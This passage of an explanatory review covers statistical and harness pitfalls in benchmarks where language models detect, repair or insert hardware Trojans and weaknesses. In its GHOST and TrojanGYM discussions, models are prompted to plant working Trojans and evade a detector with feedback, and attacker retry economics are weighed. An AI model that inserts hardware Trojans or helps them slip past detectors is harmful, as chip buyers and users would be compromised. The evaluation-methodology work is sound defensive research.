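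Xiao and colleagues describe Trojan lines as sparse, but their scores imply that these lines make up between 22% and 28% of the total, give or take a little for rounding. If E is the number of lines the classifier got wrong, an F1 of 0.88 for Trojan lines means that it correctly identified about 3.7 × E of them, and an F1 of 0.96 for clean lines means that it correctly identified about 12 × E of those. In a file with only a few malicious lines among ten thousand, the same classifier would produce far more false alarms for each real Trojan line.

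Xiao and colleagues claim that true Trojan lines consistently appear in the top 3% to 5% of the ranking, which they expect to cut manual review by more than a factor of ten. But if about a quarter of the lines are Trojan lines, the top 5% can contain only about a fifth of them. This may still be enough, since an engineer who finds one malicious line will probably find the others nearby. A better measure of review effort would be the number of lines an engineer has to read before reaching the first Trojan line, reported for each Trojan.

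### Accidental weaknesses in 32 modules

Santana and colleagues tested detection and repair together in August 2026, using Microsoft Copilot on 32 single Verilog modules. They limited the test to nine entries on MITRE's list of the most important hardware weaknesses and left out two others because those arise from a processor's internal architecture.

Copilot first classified each module, for instance as a memory controller or a debug interface, which narrowed down the weaknesses to look for. It then listed what needed protection, such as keys, and drew a graph of how data moves through the design. Next it reviewed the code with a written guide to each likely weakness and wrote a testbench. If the design failed that testbench, Copilot repaired it and tried again, up to three times.

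The main result of 27 passes in 32 includes three of the five clean modules. Of the 27 modules with a weakness, 24 (89%) passed. In one of the three failures, Copilot classified an encryption block as clock and register logic, so the guide to CWE-1300, which covers leaks through physical effects such as power consumption, was never used. In the other two, Copilot found the weakness, but in one its testbenches kept producing undefined values, and in the other the error state it added never activated.

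These results are weak evidence of how well Copilot detects weaknesses. It missed the weakness in at least one of the 27 modules that had one, so its recall was at most 26 of 27. It also reported weaknesses in all five clean modules, so its precision was at most 84% (26 of 31 flagged modules). Flagging all 32 modules without reading them would also give 84% precision, with perfect recall.

Five clean modules are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, but enough to show that it was high. If the true rate were 55%, false alarms on all five would happen only about one time in 20.

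In many of the false alarms, Copilot treated missing security features as weaknesses and recommended lock bits or access controls that the module didn't need. In one case it assumed that an attacker could control protected inputs. The guides may have encouraged false alarms, since each one directs the model to look for a particular fault. *VerilogLAVD* (2025) describes a high rate of false positives as a common problem when researchers use carefully designed prompts to give models outside knowledge about weaknesses.

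Two of the clean modules failed their testbenches. Under the procedure, Copilot should then have repaired them, but Santana and colleagues stopped it because they knew the modules were sound and a repair would probably have changed how the modules behaved. A chip firm wouldn't have known this and would have received two unnecessary edits. A test of repair should therefore include clean designs, allow the model to edit them, and count any change in behaviour as a failure.

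Precision can also vary a lot between weaknesses. *LASHED* (2025), which combines language models with conventional code analysis, had a precision of 100% for CWE-1191 and 28% for CWE-1231. It searched complete chip designs for unknown bugs. In such a test, people can calculate precision by checking each alarm, but they can't calculate recall because nobody knows how many bugs the tool missed.

### What counts as a repair

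A repair has to remove the weakness, keep the circuit's function and add no new weakness. Each condition needs its own check, because it's easy to meet one by breaking another.

The encryption core from CWE-1431 exposes intermediate results at its output before the final one is ready. A model could remove the leak by holding the output at zero forever, but the core would then no longer output encrypted data. Or it could move the intermediate results to a debug port, which would clear the original output but create a new leak.

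Early work often checked only the first condition. In one demonstration, *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023) ran a detector on a chip design, had a model repair the reported weaknesses, and ran the detector again. A repair counted as adequate if the detector no longer reported the same type of weakness in the same place. Both of the bad repairs above could pass that test.

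Checking the second condition takes some thought because a repaired circuit should behave differently from the faulty one. For the encryption core, the tester should compare the old and new outputs only in cycles when the final result is ready. The check is simpler for a Trojan planted in a clean design, because the repaired version should always match the clean design. In either case, a testbench written by the model that made the repair isn't enough.

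The third condition requires a scan of the whole repaired module for any weakness, including types it didn't have before. *REFORGE* (Hossain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate records for all three conditions, and for the repaired circuit's area, speed and power. Its security check compares the findings before and after the repair, and is also meant to catch "masked" fixes, where the weakness is still there but the detector no longer finds it. In a side experiment, 90 such scans recorded 53 fixed findings, 70 that persisted and eight regressions, which a test for only the original weakness would have missed.

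They ran GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet and Grok 4.6 on 32 faulty designs and kept 629 repaired versions. The number that counted as repaired depended on the evidence they required:

| Evidence required | Repaired versions that have it |
|---|---:|
| The code compiles | 629 |
| It also passes the testbench and keeps behaviour that already worked | 430 |
| A complete proof also shows that it matches the correct design | 140 |
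| Its area, speed and power also stay within the limits | 109 |

Hossain and colleagues point out that using a testbench alone would give 3.9 times as many successful repairs as using the full set of checks. This ratio reflects missing evidence more than failed repairs. Of the 430 repairs that passed the testbench, 290 drop out because the tool had compared them with the correct design for at most 20 clock cycles. The other 31 drop out because there was no reference for their area, speed and power. A suite should report "failed" and "not checked" separately.

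The other 199 versions are repairs of security weaknesses in ten modules the team wrote to illustrate CWE entries. In 80 of 81 runs of the main experiment, at least one version passed the security check. But the team had no functional results for any of the 199 versions, so some may have fixed the weakness by breaking the module, like the encryption core that always outputs zero.

Repair rates also depend on the denominator. A model that finds half of the weaknesses and correctly repairs 90% of those has fixed 45% of all the weaknesses. The 90% is still worth reporting, because a firm can use it to judge how well the model would repair faults that an engineer or another tool had already located.

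### Matched safe versions

Clean modules can be too easy to tell from infected ones. If every infected module contains an unusual counter and no clean one does, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging unusual counters. A harder test requires it to distinguish dangerous code from harmless code that looks similar.

The Deception Benchmark tests this for software. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduced it in September 2026, with results for 12 models from five companies. Of its 14,822 code samples, 9,695 count towards the score, about half of them vulnerable and half safe. Most of the scored samples, 6,988, are vulnerable and safe versions of code that differ by a subtle fix. For example, two versions of a web page might both use a visitor's input to search a database, but only one lets the visitor insert commands.

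The remaining 2,707 samples use the same kind of code in different surroundings. The code looks open to attack, but in some samples a network rule or permission setting elsewhere in the system blocks the attack. The model receives both the code and the settings.

AWS tried two prompts. One asked directly for a verdict, and the other, called proof-of-exploit, asked the model to show how an attack would work:

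| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged | Vulnerabilities missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |

With the direct prompt, the 12 models found nearly all the vulnerabilities but flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. All of them would have looked excellent on a test with only vulnerable samples, like TrojanWhisper's 14 designs. With the second prompt, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. AWS considers rates below 10% for both kinds of error the minimum for practical use, and no model reached that with either prompt.

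All of these results would mean very low precision if vulnerable code were rare. If one sample in a hundred were vulnerable, GPT-5.4 with the second prompt would have the highest precision, but only about 6% of the samples it flagged would be vulnerable, given its 66.4% recall and 10.1% false-positive rate.

Models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, though. AWS generated the samples, tried them on leading models and discarded or hardened those that the models got right easily. The error rates therefore apply to code selected to fool models. The selection may also have disadvantaged the models AWS used for it, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* adds that each model answered a single prompt without tools, so the results aren't a direct measure of complete security products.

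Matched versions also allow a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the safe one. A model that flags everything gets half of the samples right but none of the pairs. AWS doesn't report this score. If every vulnerable sample had one safe partner, GPT-5.6 Sol would have got at most 7.5% of pairs right with the direct prompt, because it cleared only 7.5% of the safe code.

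Other software research supports this. In *TREAT* (2025), even the best models were much worse at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions than at judging functions one at a time. *PatchCon* (2026) notes that the usual metrics don't directly measure whether a model rates the vulnerable version as more suspicious than the fixed one.

### Do hardware suites have them?

The evaluations mostly don't pair faulty designs with clean counterparts. TrojanWhisper has no clean designs. Santana and colleagues had five, but don't describe them as counterparts of the faulty ones. The detection rate in *AttackonCTF* is recall on planted weaknesses.

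Trust-Hub and TrojanInS come closest, because many of their infected designs have a clean original. Xiao and colleagues could calculate a pairwise score from their existing results. But the clean originals are the same circuits without the Trojan and contain nothing suspicious, so a detector can tell the two versions apart by spotting any unusual logic. This may be why GPT-4o seems to have wrongly flagged only about 4% of the clean modules in TrojanInS, while much newer models flagged most of the safe code in AWS's benchmark. The tasks also differed, and a Trojan is often easier to spot than a forgotten safety check.

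Hardware versions of AWS's pairs would be fairly easy to make for accidental weaknesses. The encryption core that exposes its intermediate results could be the vulnerable version, and the one that outputs zero until the result is ready could be the safe one. For the other kind of sample, the builder could keep the faulty core and place it in a larger design that blocks its output until the ready signal rises. The core's code would look just as bad, but nobody outside the chip could read the intermediate results.

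For Trojans, the safe version needs a legitimate reason for its suspicious logic. Many chips contain a watchdog, a counter that resets the system if the software stops responding. It counts for a long time and then interrupts normal operation, much like a denial-of-service Trojan. It is harmless because the data sheet describes it, so the defender would also need the data sheet.

Six of GHOST's failed attempts contain payloads that never acted. Labelling those designs "safe" would count a useful warning as a false alarm, because an engineer would still want to know about malicious-looking code that happens not to work.

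Hardware samples can be easier to label than software samples. AWS used repeated reviews to decide which samples were safe and removed those that stayed in dispute. The builder of a hardware suite can often run an equivalence check against a trusted design instead, which would settle most disagreements about the circuit's outputs.

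## Comparing models over repeated attempts

Llama 3's one success out of nine in the main GHOST results was a Trojan that shuts down the SRAM controller, the same task that Faruque and colleagues repeated in their side experiment. The full prompt worked in only two of ten attempts in that experiment, so Llama 3's success was probably luck, and it could easily have scored zero.

### Why the answers vary

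A language model writes one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. At a temperature of 1.0, which GHOST used for all three models, the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a working Trojan on one attempt and a broken one on the next. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory gives the same answer every time.

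In practice it often doesn't, as *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found for an early ChatGPT. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), attributes this mainly to the varying load on the provider's servers. A server processes several requests together, and the size of that batch can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

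Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two harnesses, ten times per setting, on 500 software bugs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

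With 500 tasks, much of the random variation between runs averages out, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. If the tasks in a hardware suite were equally unpredictable, the standard deviation would be about 5 points for 50 tasks and 11 points for nine.

Other tasks give steadier results. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 scored close to 96% in each of three runs, although the number of valid answers changed between runs for ten of the 43 requirements. A tester can't know in advance how much the results will vary, so they need to repeat at least some of the attempts.

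### Success per attempt and within k attempts

The success rate per attempt, also called pass@1, is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Success within k attempts, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds, also averaged over the tasks.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Its pass@k is 30% for every k. A second model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Both models would score about 30% with one attempt per task, but two attempts per task would be enough to tell them apart. The first model's two results would always agree, while the second's would differ on about 42% of the tasks.

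To estimate pass@k, the tester makes n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give this estimator for one task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Llama 3 succeeded in two of its ten attempts on the SRAM controller. There are 252 ways to choose five of those ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so its estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

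Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which would give 67% here, produces estimates that are too low on average. The tester also has to apply the estimator to each task separately and then average the results. Pooling all the attempts first would hide the difference between the two models with a 30% rate.

The pass@k formula assumes that the attempts are independent samples from the same prompt. If the model gets an error message or a detector's result before it tries again, as in TrojanGYM, each new attempt depends on the previous one, so "success within four rounds" is a different measurement from pass@4.

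### Who can afford to retry

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. One of their models solved 37.7% of 164 Python problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to pick out a correct answer, and 44.5% when they chose without the tests, taking the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability.

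An attacker who inserts a Trojan can usually check whether each attempt worked, because they have the clean design and know the trigger they asked for. They can compile and simulate each attempt and discard the failures, so pass@k, with k set by their budget, is the better measure of what they could achieve. But they usually don't know which detector a buyer will use and can't check whether it will miss the Trojan, so pass@k for evading that detector would overstate their chances.

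Attempts can also be very cheap. At the prices Faruque and colleagues list, GPT-4 tokens cost at least 50 times as much as Llama 3 tokens. For the price of one GPT-4 attempt, an attacker could have made about 50 with Llama 3, and at a 20% success rate at least one of them would almost certainly have worked. Writing the activation tests by hand probably cost more than the attempts.

A defender who reviews a purchased block has no known answer to check a model's reports against. If ten runs give six different reports, the defender cannot tell which is right, so pass@1 is the figure to use. The defender could raise an alarm whenever any run flags the block, but this makes false alarms more likely, as with the four networks in TrojanGYM.

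Someone who relies on a detector every day may also want to know how consistent it is. Bjarnason and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. They estimate it for each task as C(c, k) / C(n, k). One of their models had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

Whether a firm can safely let a model attempt a repair many times depends on how well the firm can check the result. Ten attempts are safe if it can prove the repaired block equivalent to a trusted design, but not if it has only a weak testbench, because more attempts also mean more chances for a bad repair to pass.

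The best temperature also depends on the measure. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because retries help more when the answers differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right varies from question to question. At temperature 0, it always answers correctly where that chance was above 50% and always incorrectly where it was below. The run-to-run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples. In an insertion test, temperature 0 would make a model that sometimes solves a task look like one that never does, hiding what an attacker could get by retrying.

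### How uncertain is 8 out of 9?

GPT-4 succeeded in eight of its nine GHOST attempts, or 89%. The usual error bar for a success rate p over n attempts extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This method assumes a large sample. With only nine attempts, it gives a range of 68% to 109%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%.

The Wilson interval works much better for small ones. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

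(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the three models in GHOST, this gives:

| Model | Successes | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 9 | 89% | 57% to 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 9 | 56% | 27% to 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 9 | 11% | 2% to 44% |

GPT-4 succeeded in eight of nine attempts, or 88.9%. Nine attempts are too few to justify reporting the rate to a decimal place, since GPT-4 might succeed on nearly every task of this kind or on little more than half of them.

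The uncertainty also affects pass@k. Llama 3 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which gives an interval of about 6% to 51% for its success rate. At the ends of that interval, pass@5 would be 25% and 97%, so the estimate of 78% is very rough.

### Attempts on the same design

The Wilson interval assumes that the attempts are independent, but in GHOST they aren't. Each model made nine attempts, three on each of three designs. If a model misreads how the UART handles its data, it may fail all three attempts on that design for the same reason.

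More attempts on the same designs don't solve this. Suppose a model makes ten attempts on each of 20 designs and succeeds in half of the 200. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 3.5 points. If the model instead always succeeded or always failed on any given design, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the standard error would be 11 points. Real suites fall between these extremes. For three language benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller found that allowing for the groups multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0.

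Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

One remedy is to resample by design, a form of what statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Draw designs at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample has as many designs as the suite. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
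2. For each design drawn, take all of its tasks and attempts together.
3. Calculate the score on this sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

"Design" should mean whatever the tasks have in common. The clean module and its four infected versions in TrojanInS count as one design, as do all 28 AES entries in Trust-Hub.

Resampling designs requires a fair number of them, and GHOST has only three. GPT-4's only failure was on the UART, so every resample scores between 67% and 100%. That range is narrower than the Wilson interval, even though resampling is supposed to account for more uncertainty. Three designs are too few to show how much results vary from one design to another. GHOST's result shows that GPT-4 did well on these three designs, but not how well it would do on others.

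### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is usually more precise than comparing their total scores. Some tasks are hard for both models, and a paired comparison keeps chance variation in the number of hard tasks from adding noise to the estimated difference between the models.

For tasks with one attempt each, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the tasks on which one model succeeded and the other failed, and tests whether they favor one model more than chance would explain. GPT-4 and Gemini both succeeded on four of GHOST's nine tasks. GPT-4 alone succeeded on another four, and Gemini alone on one, the denial-of-service Trojan for the UART. A split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would happen by chance 37.5% of the time (p = 0.375). GHOST is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-4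 was better than Gemini at these tasks.

The evidence that GPT-4 outperforms Llama 3 is stronger. GPT-4 succeeded on seven tasks where Llama 3 failed, and the reverse never happened, which gives p = 0.016. But this test also treats the tasks as independent. If each design counts only once, GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on three designs out of three. If the models were equally good, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. A test that counts designs this way needs at least six of them to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

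Whether two models differ significantly depends on which cases each succeeded in, as well as on their totals. In TrojanGYM, Claude Opus 4.5 evaded the detector in 11 of 16 combinations, and each of the other models did so in four. McNemar's test gives p = 0.016 if another model's four were all among Claude's 11, but p = 0.09 if only one of them was.

With several attempts per task, the tester can calculate the difference between the two models' success rates on each task, then average those differences. Resampling by hardware design gives an interval for that average. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for such paired and grouped comparisons, using routines that are all decades old, according to its documentation.

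Before running anything, the tester can work out how large a difference the suite could detect. Miller's formula for the smallest one, with an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold, comes to:

2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. The term ω² is how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies from task to task, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between one model's attempts at the same task. The table below assumes independent tasks, success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Then σ₁² and σ₂² are 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. (Miller uses 1/9 for ω² in his own example, but his formula gives 1/12.)

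| Tasks | One attempt each | Ten attempts each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 60 points | 32 points |
| 50 | 26 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

The figures for nine tasks are rough because the formula assumes a large sample, but they show why GHOST couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from Gemini even though their scores were 33 points apart. Making ten attempts per task roughly halves the smallest detectable difference. Further attempts help less and less because they reduce only the noise between attempts, so detecting even smaller differences requires adding more designs to the suite.

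Bjarnason and colleagues give a less demanding figure of nine runs per model to detect a 2-point difference. Their calculation covers only the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks, so it applies to whether one model is better on those tasks. Miller's formula also accounts for the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen.

### What to report

Most of these calculations are easy for a reader to redo if the tester publishes the right details:

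- The number of designs, tasks and attempts per task, and the result of every attempt. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), two models had the same best score on a task, 0.80, but only one of them could repeat it.
- Whether the attempts were separate or followed feedback.
- The temperature, the other sampling settings, the token limits and the full prompt, as far as it is safe to publish.
- The exact model version, the company that hosted it and the dates of the runs.
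- The cost per attempt in tokens, money and time, including the hours people spent on checking.
- Refusals, time-outs and technical errors, counted separately, and the rule for retrying after them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry policies and time-outs among the things that make results vary between trials.
- A confidence interval that allows for tasks with a shared design, and a paired comparison for any claim that one model beats another.

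*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does part of this comparison well. It covers 432 configurations per task, with five runs each, and reports the completion rate separately from the scores of completed runs. Even with five runs, the intervals for single configurations were wide.

Hardware-security papers report much less. Here is how GHOST compares with the more recent *AttackonCTF*:

| Item | GHOST | *AttackonCTF* |
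|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One per task | Three runs per setting |
| Result of each attempt | Yes | No |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Dated model version | GPT-4 only | None |
| Cost | Price per token | Not given |
| Refusals | Not given | Not given |
| Time-outs | For the detector only | Not given |
| Interval or spread between runs | Not given | Not given |

The paired tests above are possible only because GHOST's results list every attempt. GHOST also reports that Groq hosted Llama 3 for the main experiment and Together.ai hosted it for the side experiment, so the two companies may have run the model slightly differently.

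*AttackonCTF* repeats its runs but doesn't report the spread between them, so a reader can't tell how much the repetition helped. Its temperature setting is puzzling, because *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. The denominator of its detection rates is also unclear. The benchmark has 50 vulnerabilities, but the rates on the original code, 83.3%, 75.0% and 77.1%, match 40, 36 and 37 out of 48. No whole number out of 50, or out of the 300 results that two models and three runs would produce, rounds to 77.1%. Perhaps the researchers left out two vulnerabilities or some runs failed, and a table of individual results would show which.

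## Separating the model's ability from the prompt and the tools

A statistical test can show that a gap between two scores is larger than chance would explain, but not that the gap comes from the models. If one model could run a simulator and the other couldn't, part of the gap is due to the simulator.

### What changes while the model stays the same

Six parts of a harness commonly affect a score. The last column gives a comparison that would show how much each one contributes.

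| Part | How it can raise the score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Role and context in the prompt | The model learns what kind of Trojan or weakness the tester has in mind | The same request without them |
| Self-review | The model corrects its own mistakes | A fresh attempt that uses as many tokens as the review |
| Compiler or simulator feedback | Error messages show the model what to fix | The same number of attempts without the messages |
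| Retrieved documents | They supply facts the model lacks | Unrelated documents of the same length |
| Several cooperating agents (copies of a model with separate instructions) | Each agent handles one part of the job or checks another agent | One agent with the same total number of tokens |
| Limits on time and attempts | Looser limits leave more room to search and retry | The same harness at several limits |

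Hardware-security researchers use systems that refine their answers with tool output, retrieve documents or divide the work among agents. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey these systems in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*.

The effect of feedback is easy to misjudge because feedback usually comes with extra attempts. In TrojanGYM, the models evaded the detector in eight of 64 cases on the first attempt and in 23 after up to four attempts with feedback. But if every attempt had a one in eight chance of success, four attempts without feedback would succeed at least once in about 26 of the 64 cases. The chances probably varied between cases, which would lower that figure, so the feedback may still have helped. Running four separate attempts per case without feedback would show how much it helped.

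The feedback should also come from different tests than the final score. Otherwise the model can fit its answer to the inputs used for scoring.

### How large the effect can be

A recent example outside hardware involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

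The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

TNW also admits that in its launch coverage it compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

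The effect on hardware tasks won't necessarily be as large. A model that adds a Trojan to a 52-line memory controller in one answer has no earlier steps to keep track of. The performance of an agent that searches a whole chip over hundreds of steps could drop much more if the harness discarded its reasoning.

### Running every model with every harness

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every model attempts the same tasks with every harness. Suppose a tester gives models A and B 100 insertion tasks, first with a bare prompt and then with a compiler and a simulator:

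| Model | Bare prompt | With tools | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| B | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

B leads by 15 points without tools, and A leads by 10 points with them. This could happen if A usually gets the circuit logic right but makes many syntax errors, which the compiler helps it fix, while B makes fewer of them but uses error messages poorly.

Averaging over the two harnesses would give A 40% and B 42.5%, which hides the reversal. Testing A only with tools and B only without them would be worse, because A would appear to lead by 25 points and nobody could tell how much of that lead came from the tools.

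Even all four results leave some doubt about which model does better with tools. The tools help A by 25 points more than B, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points if the results are treated as independent samples of 100 tasks each. That is good evidence that A benefits more. But A's 10-point lead with tools has a margin of about 14 points, so B might be level or slightly ahead. A lead of that size would exceed its margin with about 190 tasks per sample.

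A crossed design shows how much the whole harness contributes, but not which part is responsible. To find out, the tester can run an ablation, which means removing one part at a time and rerunning the tasks. For a harness with six parts, testing every combination on four models, with 50 tasks and five attempts at each, would take 64,000 attempts. Testing only the full harness, the bare prompt and the six versions with one part missing would take 8,000.

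Removing one part at a time from the full harness can miss the effect of parts that do the same job. If compiler feedback and self-review catch the same syntax errors, either one alone might raise success from 30% to 60%. Removing just one would then change nothing, and the tester might conclude that neither matters. Adding each part separately to the bare prompt would reveal the mistake, but it can miss the effect of parts that depend on each other. For example, a testbench the model writes is of little use without a simulator to run it, so adding the testbench alone would show little benefit.

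The tester also has to develop the prompts fairly. If someone spends a week adjusting a harness to model A and then runs model B with it unchanged, the results in the crossed table will still be biased towards A. Testers can reduce this bias by putting the same effort into adjusting the harness to each model, using tasks that don't count towards the score.

### GHOST's three prompting strategies

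GHOST's prompt combines a hardware-security expert role for the model, context about the kind of Trojan wanted, and an instruction to review the result. Faruque and colleagues always use the three together in their 2024 preprint, so we can't tell from the results which of them matters.

The journal version comes closer. In their side experiment with Llama 3, Faruque and colleagues added the strategies one after another, with ten attempts at each stage. Their percentages work out to these counts:

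| Prompt | Compiled | Also passed the original tests | Trojan worked after synthesis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Context | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Context and role | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Context, role and self-review | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The experiment can't support their conclusion that all three components are necessary. They didn't test context and self-review without the role, so the role may contribute nothing. The difference between two working Trojans in ten and none in ten could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.47 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

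The evidence for self-review is stronger on the original tests, where the number of designs that passed rose from two to seven (p = 0.07). But five of those seven contained a Trojan that never activated. Such a Trojan is less likely to disturb the circuit, so weaker Trojans may explain part of the improvement.

It is also unclear what the self-review consisted of. Faruque and colleagues write that the review corrects errors before the model generates code, and in their algorithm the model revises a design that doesn't meet the instructions. But the preprint's prompt has the model write the code first and the explanation afterwards, and the sample program makes only one request. If the experiment worked that way, the model had finished the code before it began the review. Any benefit would have come from the model reading the extra instructions, which doesn't require a second request.

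These results cover one model, one memory controller and one kind of payload. GPT-4 had few of Llama 3's coding problems, so it might gain much less from the same prompt.

### SecureRAG-RTL with and without retrieval

In *SecureRAG-RTL*, Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues (2026) took modules from the 2021 Hack@DAC hardware-security competition and planted further flaws in clean ones. This gave them 14 designs, each with a different type of vulnerability. They tested whether 18 models could find the flaws, first with a prompt alone and then with retrieval.

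In the retrieval runs, a language model writes a summary of the design, and a small program extracts keywords such as "key" or "debug port". The software compares both with a database of 50 hardware CWE entries and selects the ten closest. The model under test then receives the code, the summary and the ten entries, and decides for each entry whether the design has that weakness.

| Models | Found without retrieval | Found with retrieval | Gain |
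|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six small (up to 4 billion parameters) | 12 of 84 (14%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 26 points |
| Six medium (up to 11 billion) | 25 of 84 (30%) | 44 of 84 (52%) | 23 points |
| Six leading commercial models | 42 of 84 (50%) | 76 of 84 (90%) | 40 points |

All 18 models found more vulnerabilities with retrieval, and their ranking changed. Without retrieval, GPT-5 found eight of the 14 vulnerabilities and Gemini 2.5 Pro found seven. With it, Gemini found all 14 and GPT-5 found 12. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, went from three to nine and overtook three models of about 7 billion that had each found four without retrieval. With 14 designs, gaps of one or two could easily be luck, but the changes in rank show how easily a ranking can depend on the harness.

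The leading models gained the most in percentage points, but the small models nearly tripled their score while the leading ones less than doubled theirs. Hasan and colleagues' report that smaller models benefit most is therefore true only in relative terms. The claim that models of 3 to 4 billion parameters can replace the leading ones with "negligible loss in accuracy" also doesn't fit these results, because the best of them found 64% of the vulnerabilities and the leading group averaged 90%.

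The small models' own summaries often failed to retrieve the right CWE entry, so Hasan and colleagues had a leading model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro write the summaries instead. Some of the small models' improvement may therefore reflect the leading model's understanding of the circuit. Testing the small models with only the summary, and then with only the CWE entries, would show how much each contributes.

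The harness also differed between models. Models with small context windows judged the ten entries one at a time, while the others saw all ten together. The researchers used the other commercial models through APIs, but they didn't yet have API access to GPT-5, so they used it through OpenAI's website. GPT-5 may have run with different settings or hidden instructions there, so the gap of two vulnerabilities between it and Gemini can't be attributed to the models alone.

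A bigger problem is that the six leading models could have detected just as many vulnerabilities in total by accepting all ten listed entries for every design, without reading the code. Hasan and colleagues recorded how often the list contained the right entry when each model wrote its own summaries. For these six models, it did in 76 of 84 cases, and they detected exactly 76 vulnerabilities. The two figures also match individually for four of the six models.

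The models probably didn't do that, since the paper includes an example of one rejecting an entry. They also became better at quoting the faulty code. The average overlap between the lines Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted and the correct ones rose from about 33% to 56%, although the overlap was only 4% for one vulnerability counted as found. But the paper doesn't report how often the models raised false alarms. Its dataset includes a corrected version of every design, so running the same test on those 14 files would measure this.

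Another useful control would replace the ten retrieved entries with ten random ones. If the models still improved, much of the benefit would come from having a checklist, regardless of what was on it.

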